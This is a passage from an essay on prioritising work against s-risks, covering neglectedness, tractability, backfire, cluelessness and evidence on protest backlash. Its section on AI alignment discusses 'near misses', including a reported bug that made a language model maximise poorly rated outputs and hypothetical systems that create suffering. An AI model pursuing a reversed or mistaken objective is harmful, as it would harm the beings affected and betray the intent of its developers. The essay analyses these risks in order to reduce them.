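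If returns are logarithmic, a small extra donation achieves ten times as much when a field has $1 million in funding as when it has $10 million. Calling a field "very neglected" without giving a figure therefore allows very different conclusions about what a donation would achieve.

Knowing the total funding for s-risk work would not be enough to choose an intervention, because the choice depends on how the money is divided among problems. Citing a 2022 assessment, DiGiovanni describes preventing conflict between AI systems as neglected even compared with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Someone considering such work needs to know how much effort the problem receives from all organisations.

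Neglectedness also depends on future effort, since a problem that looks neglected today may receive plenty of attention before it becomes urgent. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that, all else equal, people should prefer to work early and on risks that might come early. He expects more people to join later, when they can still work on distant risks. For s-risks, this favours work on possible lock-in points in the next few decades, since only people alive before then can influence them.

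### Work that others do for their own reasons

Counting only the money spent on reducing s-risks can make an intervention look more neglected than it is. For example, many people already try to reduce political polarisation for the sake of better government.

Suppose A in the worked example is polarisation, the $10 million comes from people concerned about s-risks, and others spend $190 million on equally useful work. The total spent on A is then $200 million, and an extra $1 million solves 2% × log₂(1.005) of the problem. That averts 0.0144 units, the same as in B. A no longer has its 19-fold advantage, although the problem is as important as before and doubling all the work would still solve 2% of it.

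80,000 Hours calls work with other aims *indirect effort* and usually leaves it out of the neglectedness score, correcting for it under tractability instead. Doubling only the $10 million of direct work, with the other $190 million unchanged, increases total resources by 5%, which solves about 0.14% of the problem rather than 2%. Using that lower figure, an extra $1 million averts roughly 0.02 units, close to the previous answer. Either method works, but counting only the $10 million while keeping the 2% creates a false advantage.

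Indirect work is usually less targeted than direct work. A programme that brings voters together over local services may do little to prevent the kind of hostility that could lead to catastrophic conflict. If each dollar of the $190 million is a tenth as useful for preventing s-risks as a dollar of direct work, the whole sum counts as $19 million. A then has an effective total of $29 million, and an extra $1 million averts about 0.098 units, nearly seven times as much as in B. The choice between A and B therefore depends heavily on the discount applied to indirect work, which nobody can measure well.

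80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only if people have neglected the problem for bad reasons, such as not valuing those it affects. It cites an argument that anyone who cares about something several times as much as the average person should expect to achieve several times as much, by their own standards, by working on it. Citizens have far more reasons of their own to want less polarisation than to protect artificial minds or animals on distant planets, so work for such beings is more likely to have good opportunities left.

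Work on polarisation could still be worthwhile, because polarisation may raise the risk of so many bad outcomes that even a crowded field is worth joining. Some parts of the field may also be much less crowded, such as work on relations between the few countries most able to settle space. Anyone who chooses such a part has to estimate its importance separately and cannot credit it with all the benefits of a less polarised world.

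### Objections to the formula

80,000 Hours designed its framework to compare whole problems, such as global health and climate change, but most proposals for reducing s-risks are specific approaches, such as a new voting system or a way of designing AI systems. An approach may be able to solve only part of a problem, however much money it receives, and the formula doesn't show this limit. Suppose voting reform could remove at most a tenth of a problem worth 100 units. Someone who enters 100 units under importance and the small budget of voting reformers under neglectedness will overestimate the value of voting reform tenfold.

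The remedy is to define the problem as the part that the approach can reach, and to use that definition for all three factors. In this case, importance is 10 units, and the resources include everyone who works on that part. 80,000 Hours gives similar advice, and warns that people can make a problem look more pressing by defining it narrowly. For example, malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is one of the most promising parts of global health.

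For a single project, it may be simpler to multiply the chance of success by the suffering averted than to use the formula. A $1 million project with a 1% chance of averting 30 units averts 0.3 units in expectation, slightly more than the extra million in A. 80,000 Hours considers direct estimates sensible where good data exist, but very hard for political advocacy, original research and fields with no well-studied interventions. Nearly all s-risk work is in one of those groups. Direct estimates are still a useful check because they require people to specify what they would spend the money on.

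Another objection is that the three factors are not independent. A neglected problem can look important because nobody has solved it and tractable because nobody has tried the easy solutions. Someone who then adds a bonus for neglectedness has counted the same fact three times. Neglect can also be a sign of low tractability. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* imagined an excellent project to reduce air pollution in China that could not spend any foreign money because of funding regulations, which would give donors a good reason to neglect it.

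*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* replies that many of these complaints apply to the informal version of the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework. With exact definitions, as *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* also shows, the middle terms cancel and the product is always good done per extra dollar. This answers the charge of double counting, provided that people keep to the definitions. But because the formula is true by definition, it doesn't show how to find the numbers. Splitting the estimate saves work only if people can judge tractability without already knowing what the next dollar would do, and the assumption of logarithmic returns makes that possible.

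That assumption is weakest in small fields. Cotton-Barratt expects it to break down towards the beginning and end of a field's development. Another commenter on the 2022 essay gave the example of a COVID-19 vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on one at the start, but raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have given no appreciable chance of solving the problem, because neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have given an appreciable chance. A different commenter had studied adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found no organisation that could take the money.

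If returns increase at first, the formula overrates tiny fields. It also gives no answer when nobody works on a problem, since no percentage increase turns zero into a positive sum. But early work can attract later funding, so a first grant may be valuable even if it solves nothing itself. 80,000 Hours also doubts that returns increase even in very small fields, because the first attempts reveal a lot about whether a problem is solvable.

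How much neglectedness matters depends on the intervention. Even the first research paper can be useful, and Cotton-Barratt considers the first book on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) much more valuable than the 101st. But a law or treaty needs enough votes or signatures, so money that brings a campaign only halfway may be wasted. For such campaigns, people should estimate the total cost and the chance that others will help pay for it, instead of assuming that the first $1 million does the most good.

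### Dropping a candidate as too hard to influence

Baumann left out interventions that he considered too difficult to influence, without saying where he drew the line. The 2022 essay on tractability offers some guidance by listing three signs that a problem is highly intractable: the next doubling of resources would be unusually unproductive, a solution may be impossible even in theory, or nobody has a plan of attack. For the last, it quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who recalled that Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because it had no way to approach them. Similarly, in Cotton-Barratt's model, tractability is very low if success is probably impossible, as with a perpetual motion machine, or certainly a long way off, as with sending people to other stars.

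Contingency and persistence add two more grounds for exclusion in the case of s-risks. One can ask of any candidate:

- What would people do with twice the resources, and how would that change the outcome?
- Would the change probably happen anyway, or fail to happen whatever they did?
- Would it last until the danger arises, or until the world enters a persistent state?

An intervention should be ruled out if its supporters cannot describe plausible steps by which it would reduce suffering, or if one of those steps would almost certainly fail. A low chance of success is not reason enough to rule it out, because the formula already accounts for that.

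For example, nobody can reach animals that might live on other planets, so a programme to vaccinate them has no workable plan and can be ruled out. DiGiovanni proposes the more modest aim of making future space settlers more willing to help such animals if they find them. People can work on that now, though it is unclear whether the attitude would last. Baumann's idea of distributing future technology is a borderline case, because concrete ways of doing it are hard to see. By the standard used here, a campaign for it should be dropped for now, but a small study to look for a workable method could be kept.

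A candidate should be dropped, however important the problem, when the only support for its tractability figure is that it is not exactly zero. Suppose problem C accounts for 100,000 units of suffering and has a budget of $1 million, and someone guesses that doubling the budget would solve one millionth of the problem. The extra $1 million would avert 0.1 units, about seven times as much as in B. But nobody can tell a millionth from a billionth in a case like this, and with a billionth the extra money would avert only 0.0001 units.

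Such decisions should be open to revision. 80,000 Hours looks for signs of tractability such as progress in related fields, or promising ideas that people can test cheaply. Someone who has dropped a candidate can estimate its value again if one of these signs appears. Years of serious work without progress should count against a candidate, and may be a reason to drop one that once passed.

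## Checking whether an intervention could increase suffering

The formula for good done per extra dollar multiplies a problem's importance, its neglectedness and its tractability, which is the share of the problem that more resources would solve. People who estimate this share at 2% or 10% have already assumed that the work makes the problem smaller. If it makes the problem larger, importance and neglectedness multiply the damage. A mistake about an important problem adds more suffering than one about a minor problem, and even a small budget can have a large effect in a neglected field. The share can be negative in the formula, but people who estimate tractability rarely consider this.

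An intervention's sign is positive if it reduces suffering and negative if it increases it. Suppose an intervention has a 55% chance of averting 10 units of suffering and a 45% chance of adding 10 units. It reduces expected suffering by 5.5 − 4.5 = 1 unit. If the chances are 49% and 51% instead, it increases expected suffering by 0.2 units. Someone who counted only the successes would value the intervention at 5.5 units in the first case and 4.9 in the second, and would see little difference between them even though the sign has changed. But nobody can tell a 55% chance from a 49% chance when the effects lie centuries ahead.

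More generally, if an intervention averts G units of suffering when it works and adds H units when it backfires, it reduces expected suffering only if its chance of working is above H ÷ (G + H). If G and H are equal, the threshold is 50%. If H is 99 times G, the threshold is 99%, and people should drop an intervention that works 98 times out of 100.

Uncertainty about whether an intervention would reduce or increase suffering also makes research more valuable. If a study could show in advance whether the intervention with the 55% chance would work, people would go ahead only if it would, and its expected value would rise from 1 unit to 5.5. Real studies reveal much less, but one may still be worthwhile when the stakes are high and the effect is too uncertain to justify a campaign.

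An intervention can backfire without provoking any hostile reaction. Three of the best-known proposals for reducing s-risks could do so.

### Moral circle expansion

Vinding, in *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering* (2018), describes how winning moral concern for animals or artificial minds could make things worse:

1. A campaign convinces people that a certain kind of being matters.
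2. Many popular ethical views favour larger populations of beings that matter, as long as their lives meet certain conditions, which are often loose.
3. People who hold these views and have the means to settle space create many more of these beings.
4. Some of the new lives are miserable. If people had remained indifferent, most of these beings might never have existed.

Vinding quotes Brian Tomasik, one of the first writers on s-risks, as observing that most people who care about wild animals want to preserve their habitats, partly because they pay too little attention to how much the animals suffer there. Similarly, people who care about digital minds might want to create as many happy ones as possible and accept the risk that some will suffer.

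Suppose that without a campaign, future people would run 1,000 digital minds as tools, and half of them would suffer. With the campaign, people would create a million digital minds for the minds' own sake and treat them so well that only 1% would suffer. The rate of suffering would fall fiftyfold, but the number of victims would rise from 500 to 10,000. Total suffering rises whenever the population grows by a larger factor than the rate of suffering falls.

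Strict moral standards do not necessarily prevent astronomical suffering. Vinding imagines a society that accepts one day of the worst suffering only in return for ten years of the most sublime happiness. If 10³⁰ beings live for a hundred years each, this rule permits more than 10²⁸ years of the worst suffering. Even if the society required 10¹⁵ times as much happiness, the rule would still permit over 10 trillion years of such suffering.

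The argument depends on why future people would create the beings in question. If they do it out of love for life, greater concern for these beings could lead people to create more of them. If they want cheap labour or subjects for experiments, the danger is indifference, and greater concern should help. Factory farming is an example of the second case, which is some evidence that indifference can also produce enormous populations. Vinding thinks there is a low but significant chance that a narrower moral circle would lead to less suffering, but still expects moral circle expansion to be quite beneficial overall.

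### Near misses in AI alignment

Work on AI alignment could prevent s-risks, because an uncontrolled AI system might run suffering simulations or start destructive conflicts. But an attempt that almost succeeds could be worse than no attempt. Tomasik calls this a near miss and explains the danger in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips would create suffering only as a by-product. As developers bring a system closer to human values, its goals start to involve sentient beings, and a small remaining error could have terrible results for them.

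In his simplest example, which he hopes is unrealistic, a system is told to maximise a perfect numerical measure of human values. A cosmic ray or a programmer's mistake reverses the sign, and the system produces the worst possible outcome by human standards. In a slightly more realistic example, people ask a system to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its model of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the creatures suffer from depression or schizophrenia. The second future would contain far less suffering than the first, because the system is not optimising for suffering.

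Sign errors happen. DiGiovanni cites a low-stakes case that OpenAI researchers reported in 2019, in which a bug made a language model learn to maximise outputs that people rated poorly instead of avoiding them. Tomasik cites a typo from the 2016 US presidential campaign. A member of Hillary Clinton's IT staff meant to tell an aide that a hackers' email was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", which told the aide to trust it. A reply of gibberish would have done no harm. These cases show that such mistakes are easy to make, but not that one would survive testing in a powerful system. Possible safeguards include error-correcting memory and independent teams that each specify the goal.

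Tomasik also estimates how unlikely a sign reversal must be for it to be worth making a system care about suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain one millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. A system that cares about suffering can avert at most that millionth, while a system with the sign reversed would create nearly all the rest. Giving a system this concern would then increase expected suffering if the chance of a reversal were above about one in a million. An aim like creating happiness does not have this problem, because so little of the possible happiness exists now that a reversal would destroy very little.

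Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and has no settled view on what follows from it. The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that the reversed system reaches the physical maximum. If it reached only a thousandth of that, the threshold would be about one in a thousand. The calculation is a good reason not to write concern for suffering directly into a system's goals without strong safeguards, but it is much less relevant to alignment research in general.

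Tomasik describes the risk of a near miss as a curve that rises and then falls as alignment research in general progresses. The risk is close to zero with no research, because nobody has pointed the system towards human values, and zero with perfect research. Nobody knows which side of the peak the world is on, so it is unclear whether more research would raise or lower the risk. The curve also leaves out every other source of suffering. For example, a paperclip-maximising system would have no inhibition about simulating creatures in unbearable pain if that were useful, whereas a near-miss system might have learned enough about human values to avoid the worst agony.

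Moral circle expansion could make near misses worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so the computing power needed to simulate one human brain might be enough to simulate about 28 cow brains. Anyone who gives a cow's suffering more than 1/28 the weight of a human's would therefore count more suffering in a botched future full of simulated cows than in one full of simulated humans.

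Even perfect alignment could increase suffering, depending on whose values the system follows. DiGiovanni warns that it could give malevolent people control over a powerful technology, and that a system with ordinary human values might spread sentient life without doing much to prevent suffering. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* similarly argues that aligning AI with society's current values could lock in society's disregard for some kinds of suffering. DiGiovanni concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be robustly positive for reducing s-risks, meaning that whether it reduces or increases them depends too much on uncertain assumptions.

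This conclusion applies to alignment work as a whole, but some parts of that work look safer. Tomasik thinks people worried about near misses can probably achieve more by studying how to avoid them than by trying to change the total amount of alignment research.

### Promoting suffering-focused ethics

DiGiovanni worries that persuading people to prioritize reducing suffering could do harm, even though s-risk work has the same aim, because of how some of them would act on it. They may associate the idea with pure consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, and try to remove as much suffering as they believe they can. Because some of their beliefs about the world are wrong, more ambitious plans can do more damage.

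Tomasik's example of mercy releases shows, on a small scale, how trying to reduce suffering can increase it. Buddhist tradition encourages people to free doomed animals. Organisations have come to order birds in bulk from retailers just to release them, and hunters wait to catch the birds again. If nobody cared about the animals, this trade would not exist. The buyers could at least find out what happens to the birds, but people who try to reduce suffering in the far future will not see their mistakes.

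The effect on AI systems could be good or bad. A system that aimed only to reduce suffering would have no reason to fill the universe with supposedly happy minds, so it would avoid Tomasik's second kind of near miss. But if the sign of its goal were reversed, it would be as dangerous as a classical utilitarian system with the same error, because the worst outcome is the same under both views.

Nobody has estimated how often advocacy would lead to rash action, but it depends partly on what advocates say. DiGiovanni recommends a careful, nuanced message and the kind of philosophical reflection that open-minded people would welcome even if they disagree about how much suffering matters.

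Vinding considers promoting suffering-focused values more robust than moral circle expansion, but prefers doing both. People who care deeply about suffering but have a narrow moral circle will ignore most of the victims, while people with a wide circle and little special concern for suffering may accept a great deal of it for the sake of other goods. Baumann also suggests suffering-focused ethics to offset the risks of a larger moral circle. Combining the two weakens the main reason to expect a larger circle to backfire, because people who prioritize suffering would be slower to create vast new populations, but it does not protect against people with crude plans.

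### Counting other civilisations

Whether some interventions increase or reduce suffering also depends on whether anyone else will settle space. Discussions of s-risks usually consider only how much suffering humanity might cause. Vinding and Baumann argue in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* (2021) that humanity might also prevent suffering on a vast scale, mainly by settling places where another civilisation would have caused more suffering than humans would. The distribution of humanity's possible impacts would then have two tails, one for vast suffering caused and one for vast suffering prevented.

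Whether human settlement of a region of space increases suffering depends on how much suffering humans would cause there compared with whoever would have settled it instead. Suppose another civilisation would cause 100 units of suffering in the region. If humans settle there first, they reduce suffering by 60 units if they cause 40, but increase it by 50 if they cause 150.

Vinding and Baumann start from a simple model. If N civilisations cause S units of suffering in total, and nothing is known about how humanity differs from the rest, humanity's expected share is S/N. This average gives little information about how widely the possible outcomes vary. They compare this with animal suffering caused by humans. A random person probably increases it a little by eating meat, but some people reduce it through advocacy and a few sadists increase it greatly. They think humanity is probably more likely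 to cause suffering than to prevent it. If humanity is alone, the tail of outcomes in which it prevents suffering shrinks but does not disappear.

They also quote an estimate by Lukas Finnveden, which rests on the self-indication assumption, a disputed principle that favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. He estimates that other civilisations will have settled 95% of the reachable universe before anyone from Earth arrives, and would eventually reach about 70% of the rest. Only about 1.5% of the reachable universe would therefore stay empty without human expansion.

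If that is right, how well humanity behaves matters more than whether it expands. Preventing human extinction could reduce suffering by keeping out crueller civilisations, or increase it by allowing humans to cause more. Improving human values and cooperation looks good in both cases, because humans would cause less suffering and be more likely to do better than the civilisations they replaced. The estimate is too speculative to justify promoting space settlement, but the possibility of extreme outcomes in either direction is a good reason to prefer interventions that would reduce suffering whether or not humanity is alone.

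### Whether targeted or broad work is safer

DiGiovanni expects targeted interventions to backfire less often than broad ones because they change only a few factors, which people can understand relatively well. But a targeted plan relies on a specific model of how it will work, and it can fail if that model leaves out a single factor.

Suppose a targeted intervention has a single effect, with a 60% chance of averting 20 units of suffering and a 40% chance of adding 20. A broad intervention has 20 effects, each with a 60% chance of averting 1 unit and a 40% chance of adding 1. Each intervention averts 4 units in expectation. If the 20 effects are independent, the broad intervention has about a 13% chance of doing net harm, compared with 40% for the targeted one.

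The broad intervention loses this advantage if its harmful effects tend to occur together. In moral circle expansion, for instance, most of the harm could arise if people came to value the mere existence of certain beings, which could affect farming, conservation, space settlement and the design of digital minds all at once. The chance of net harm would then be closer to 40%.

The near-miss argument shows that targeted work can also be dangerous. It helps to ask what happens if a plan almost works. A failed project to help rival AI developers coordinate might leave the world roughly as it was, whereas a slightly wrong goal in a powerful AI system could produce the opposite of what people intended. Among targeted options, DiGiovanni thinks cooperative AI, which studies how to keep AI systems from fighting each other, is arguably more robust than general alignment work. He also favours better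 security at AI companies to keep malevolent people from taking over their systems. Of the broad options, he sees promise in norms against actions that risk immense suffering.

### The cluelessness objection

There may be other backfire risks that nobody has thought of, and some could cause an intervention that now looks safe to increase suffering overall. This is a form of the cluelessness objection, the claim that people cannot tell which actions make the far future better.

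In 2023, DiGiovanni replied that people might need to foresee events only until the world settles into a lasting state. He has since put the objection in a much stronger form. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people face a deeper problem than uncertainty. Someone who rolls a die is uncertain about the result but knows all six possibilities. People who try to improve the far future have never thought of many of the possibilities, and have only a vague idea of the others. He calls this unawareness. The argument has three premises:

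1. To justify preferring one action to another on impartial grounds, people need reason to think that its total consequences are better in expectation, as a version of themselves who could weigh every consequence would judge. It is not enough that the action seems good by a rule of thumb.
2. If people understand the consequences too vaguely, they have no reason to expect that this ideal judge would rank one action above the other, or rank them as equal. The two actions are then incomparable.
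3. People do understand the consequences that vaguely, for any pair of actions.

It follows that impartial concern for everyone affected gives people no reason to prefer any option, including doing nothing, over any other. They still have other moral reasons, such as those based on honesty or compassion.

Suppose the evidence on the intervention that either averts or adds 10 units fits any chance of success from 45% to 60%, and choosing one figure would be arbitrary. The expected value is then a range from −1 to +2 units, so the intervention is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. The two are not equally good either. If they were, a bonus of 0.1 units would make the intervention better, but it only shifts the range to between −0.9 and +2.1, which still includes zero. If the whole range were above zero, people could still say the intervention does good, but DiGiovanni thinks the ranges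 for real interventions are too wide for this.

DiGiovanni rejects the reply that unknown effects should cancel out, because not knowing their direction is different from knowing that both directions are equally likely and equally large. Another reply is that people have to choose something anyway, which is true but gives them no reason to choose one option over another. Even if the argument is right, carrying on as before could be worse than the alternative, since people who accept the argument might do better to act on their other moral reasons, for instance by helping those close to them.

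A more serious difficulty is deciding when people understand a decision too poorly to trust their best guess. Doctors and engineers also work with incomplete models, and nobody thinks they should suspend judgment. *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) objects that it is unclear where to draw the line. DiGiovanni accepts some version of this problem but thinks people understand decisions about the good of everyone affected far too poorly to trust their best guesses. He trusts intuition where people understand the mechanisms deeply and have a record of success in similar situations. In his view, they have neither when they try to improve the far future, where newly discovered considerations have repeatedly changed whether an intervention seemed good or bad.

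This is a good reason to doubt precise estimates. The third premise is much stronger, because it covers every pair of actions. Someone could accept that it is unclear whether alignment research increases or reduces suffering and still think that preventing a war between powerful AI systems is better than starting one.

### Whether good strategies are easier to find than outcomes are to predict

Vinding (2022) is more hopeful in *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies*. Chess players cannot foresee how a game will go, but they know it is bad to lose pieces for no reason. Politicians cannot predict the course of a campaign, and engineers cannot predict every problem on a building site, but both can usually find strategies that help.

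He admits that these examples involve narrow aims. When an aim covers more beings and longer periods, people become less certain about both strategies and outcomes, but he expects them to remain more certain about strategies than about outcomes. He notes that in many video games, gathering resources, learning more and strengthening your position would remain the best approach however large the game became. He considers three strategies for reducing suffering especially robust: building the movement and its capacity, promoting concern for suffering, and promoting cooperation.

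The chess analogy refutes the idea that people cannot choose well unless they can predict outcomes, but it is much weaker against DiGiovanni's version of the objection. Chess players trust their rules of thumb because the game's rules are fixed and they have seen the outcomes of many games, whereas nobody has seen how the far future turns out. People could also be less uncertain about strategies than about outcomes and still be too uncertain to tell whether a strategy would reduce or increase suffering overall.

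Vinding's three strategies are not equally safe. Promoting concern for suffering can lead to crude plans. A larger movement with more resources can change course when it learns something new, but it can also do more damage if it is mistaken. Cooperation has fewer obvious ways to backfire, and it looks good whether or not other civilisations exist.

Vinding warns that too much hesitation also has downsides. In *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, Ajantaival (2025) agrees that cluelessness need not stop people from acting, but cautions against acting too early because increasing s-risks could be the worst thing a person ever does.

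People can work out an intervention's expected value under every set of probabilities they find defensible, including a chance that it backfires for reasons nobody has thought of. If the expected value is always positive, the intervention passes. If it is positive under some sets and negative under others, they can fund research into whether the intervention would do more good than harm, or change the plan to make the known backfires less likely, for example by pairing a campaign for digital minds with a warning against creating them in large numbers. If neither would help, they should drop the intervention, however important the problem.

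## Checking whether an intervention will provoke backlash

Backlash is the kind of backfire that comes from other people's hostile reaction to an intervention or to those behind it. It differs from disagreement, which may do a campaign no harm, and from failure, which leaves the world as it was. Suppose a group asks a parliament to protect artificial minds. If most members vote no and forget about it, the campaign has failed. But if a party responds by making contempt for artificial minds part of its programme, and then passes a law against ever protecting them, the campaign has provoked a backlash that leaves artificial minds worse off than if nobody had asked.

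*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) distinguishes four ways a protest campaign can damage its own aims. It can turn the public against its demand or against the movement, and it can lead a government to weaken the policy the campaign wants or to crack down on protest. Any of these can happen without the others, so a poll showing that people dislike the activists doesn't prove that support for their cause has fallen.

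*Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) defines backlash in public opinion as a large, negative and enduring shift in attitudes toward a policy or group, in response to an event that threatens the status quo, so a week of bad press would not count.

### Why backlash matters especially for s-risks

Baumann gives two reasons for avoiding backlash in his advice on moral circle expansion. Severe conflict involving altruistic movements could create s-risks, and a serious backlash, which might be permanent, could hamper later advocacy. Moral circle expansion can also do harm without making anyone angry.

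*Why altruists should be cooperative* (Vinding, 2020) explains how the first of these might happen. If altruists are needlessly provocative, their values may become a target of ill will and revenge. This is dangerous because most people do not care enough about the beings these altruists want to help to protect them. The police and most neighbours will oppose someone who threatens a rival's children, but there might be no resistance at all to someone with advanced technology who threatens to make a million artificial minds suffer because a hated group cares about them.

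For this scenario to happen, hostility would have to last until somebody has such technology, and be strong enough then that they use it. Damage to later advocacy is much more likely. Few people work on s-risks today, and most of what they hope to achieve depends on others who will join or listen to them later. A campaign that makes the subject disreputable could do more harm by putting off recruits than good by changing policy.

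### A worked example

Suppose a campaign has a 5% chance of averting 100 units of suffering and a 40% chance of provoking a backlash that adds 20 units. Otherwise it changes nothing. The expected gain is 0.05 × 100 = 5 units and the expected loss is 0.40 × 20 = 8 units, so the campaign adds 3 units of suffering in expectation. The table shows how much each estimate would have to change, with the others fixed, for the campaign to break even.

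| Estimate | Value in the example | Value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Gain from success | 100 units | 160 units |
| Chance of backlash | 40% | 25% |
| Cost of backlash | 20 units | 12.5 units |

The result is most sensitive to errors in the estimated chance of success. An error of one percentage point in that estimate changes the result by 1 unit, while the same error in the chance of backlash changes it by 0.2 units. Campaigners who estimate their chance of success at 9% when it is really 5% will approve a campaign that does harm.

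The harm from a backlash is probably the hardest figure to estimate, because it depends on how long the hostility lasts. Suppose a backlash adds 2 units of harm for every year it continues, so a ten-year backlash adds 20. If it lasted six months, it would add 1 unit, and the campaign would avert 4.6 units in expectation. If it lasted fifty years, it would add 100 units, and the campaign would add 35 units in expectation. The campaign is worthwhile only if a backlash would end within about six years.

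A milder version of the campaign may do better even if it is less likely to succeed. With a 3% chance of success and a 5% chance of the ten-year backlash, it would avert 3 − 1 = 2 units.

### How people react to extreme protest

Much of the experimental evidence on hostile reactions concerns protest. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology site Psyciencia. Participants supported movements less if the movements used more extreme actions, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. This held for animal rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion movements. In five of the six experiments, participants' negative reactions also made them less supportive of the movement's central cause, largely regardless of their ideology or earlier views. The last three experiments suggested that people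 judged the actions immoral, then felt less emotional connection to the movement, identified with it less and so supported it less.

In *Feinberg et al., 2020*, a critique of this work, Ozden objects that everyone in such experiments sees a protest, whether moderate or extreme, while in real life far more people hear about an extreme one. This is a fair point, but it helps extreme protest only if hearing about it makes people more supportive on average. If it makes them less supportive, a larger audience means more damage.

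Extreme protest may also affect other groups in the same movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. In the first, everyone read about two animal rights groups. The researchers varied the first group's agenda (better farm conditions, or an end to all use of animals) and its tactics (peaceful marches, or actions such as blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks with blood). The second group was moderate, and its description was always the same.

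Average support for the moderate group was 5.25 when the other group used radical tactics and 5.01 when it used peaceful ones. In a second experiment, on climate groups, the averages were 73.15 and 69.31 on a different scale. Both gains were small, about 0.14 standard deviations. The moderate group seems to have gained support because it looked less radical by comparison.

In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the radical group itself from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times the moderate group's gain. A radical agenda lowered it even more, from 4.46 to 2.53, and did not significantly change support for the moderate group. People who promote unusual moral views can therefore lose support if the public sees their agenda as extreme, even if they never use radical tactics, and their more moderate allies may not benefit.

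Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics had no effect on broader attitudes, such as willingness to eat less meat, whereas most earlier experiments had found that such tactics reduced support for the cause. One possible explanation is that reading about a respectable group soon after the extreme one reversed the loss of support. They acknowledge that showing the two groups in quick succession may have made participants more likely to contrast them. They did not test what happens when opponents persuade the public that the two groups are one.

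### How long the hostility lasts

Studies of real protests give a less negative picture than the experiments, mainly because some follow opinion over time. In April 2023, the group Animal Rising delayed the start of the Grand National, the biggest horse race in Britain. Ostarek, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *Short and Long-Term Effects of Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* that people who knew about the protest had more negative attitudes towards animals immediately afterwards, but that this effect had disappeared six months later. The protest also brought Animal Rising more members and donations, according to Faunalytics' *The Long-Term Impact Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*.

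Ostarek and colleagues' study is evidence that a backlash can fade quickly. In the worked example, assuming that the backlash lasts six months turned a loss of 3 units into a gain of 4.6. The study does not show that the initial reaction was a necessary setback on the way to progress, which they suggest is possible. Attitudes towards animals improved over the six months, but The Ecologist's *The impact of protest* reports that they improved whether or not people knew about the protest, so something else may have caused the improvement.

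*Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* found no initial setback in German survey data. Concern about climate change rose by 1.62 percentage points after confrontational protests and by 0.98 points after ordinary demonstrations. The difference between the two was not statistically significant.

Averages like these can hide opposite reactions. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) examined how coverage of Last Generation, a group known for traffic blockades, affected attitudes to the more moderate Fridays for Future. The study used a language model to classify 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from German news outlets. When coverage of Last Generation increased over a 30-day period, articles and comments in left-leaning outlets became more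 favourable to Fridays for Future than coverage of Fridays for Future itself would predict, while comments in right-leaning outlets became less favourable. Neither pattern lasted over longer periods. The gap between left and right widened after Last Generation appeared, but the study cannot show that the group's protests caused this.

Polarisation is a risk factor for s-risks, so a campaign to reduce them may do net harm if it gains support on the left but loses as much on the right, even though the same result would be neutral for most campaigns. People who want to reduce s-risks should therefore check how a campaign would affect each side as well as the average.

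Berglund and colleagues studied Just Stop Oil, a British group that demanded an end to new oil and gas licences and disrupted traffic, museums and sporting events between 2022 and 2025. They found that it had not turned the public or policymakers against policies to cut net emissions to zero. Its effect on support for the climate movement and on state repression was more ambiguous. Courts sentenced five of its activists to four to five years in prison. The group attracted far more press attention than Greenpeace did, but much of the coverage was about the disruption. Almost as many articles about the group fell under "tennis" as under "climate change", and 1,353 articles over two years contained the insult "eco-zealots".

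Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest why results are less favorable to protesters in experiments than in field studies. Participants in an experiment usually meet an invented group for the first time, and their first reaction may be annoyance. The public hears about real groups repeatedly, and may get used to them or stop paying attention.

But hostility does not always fade. *Legitimacy in the Repertoire of Contention*, a study of Black Lives Matter activists, cites research by Wasow that links violent US protests between 1960 and 1972 to a shift of white voters towards the Republicans large enough to tip an election. The activists interviewed knew that violence could hurt their movement but still saw riots as necessary.

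### Whether reforms provoke backlash

People may resent a blockade without resenting the reform the protesters demand. Before the US Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage in June 2015, commentators on both sides of politics warned that moving too fast would turn the public against gay people. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016) tested such warnings in *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash*, using 2,402 people recruited online. Each person read one of four invented news stories, chosen at random. The stories were about a state court legalising same-sex marriage, a state legislature doing so, a gay pride parade and, as a comparison, gun control.

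The researchers then measured support for same-sex marriage, warmth towards gay men and lesbians, and how much the issue mattered to each person. They found no backlash, even among evangelical Christians and people who favour social hierarchy. To check whether the invented stories had been too weak to provoke backlash, they surveyed a new sample in June 2013, in the days after the Supreme Court decided two major cases in favour of gay rights, and found that opinions had barely changed.

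Bishin and colleagues also used other survey data to argue that backlash had not occurred earlier in the issue's history. However, their 2013 sample could not have revealed hostility that took months to build. They left open whether backlash might appear in people's behaviour, among political leaders or against other groups.

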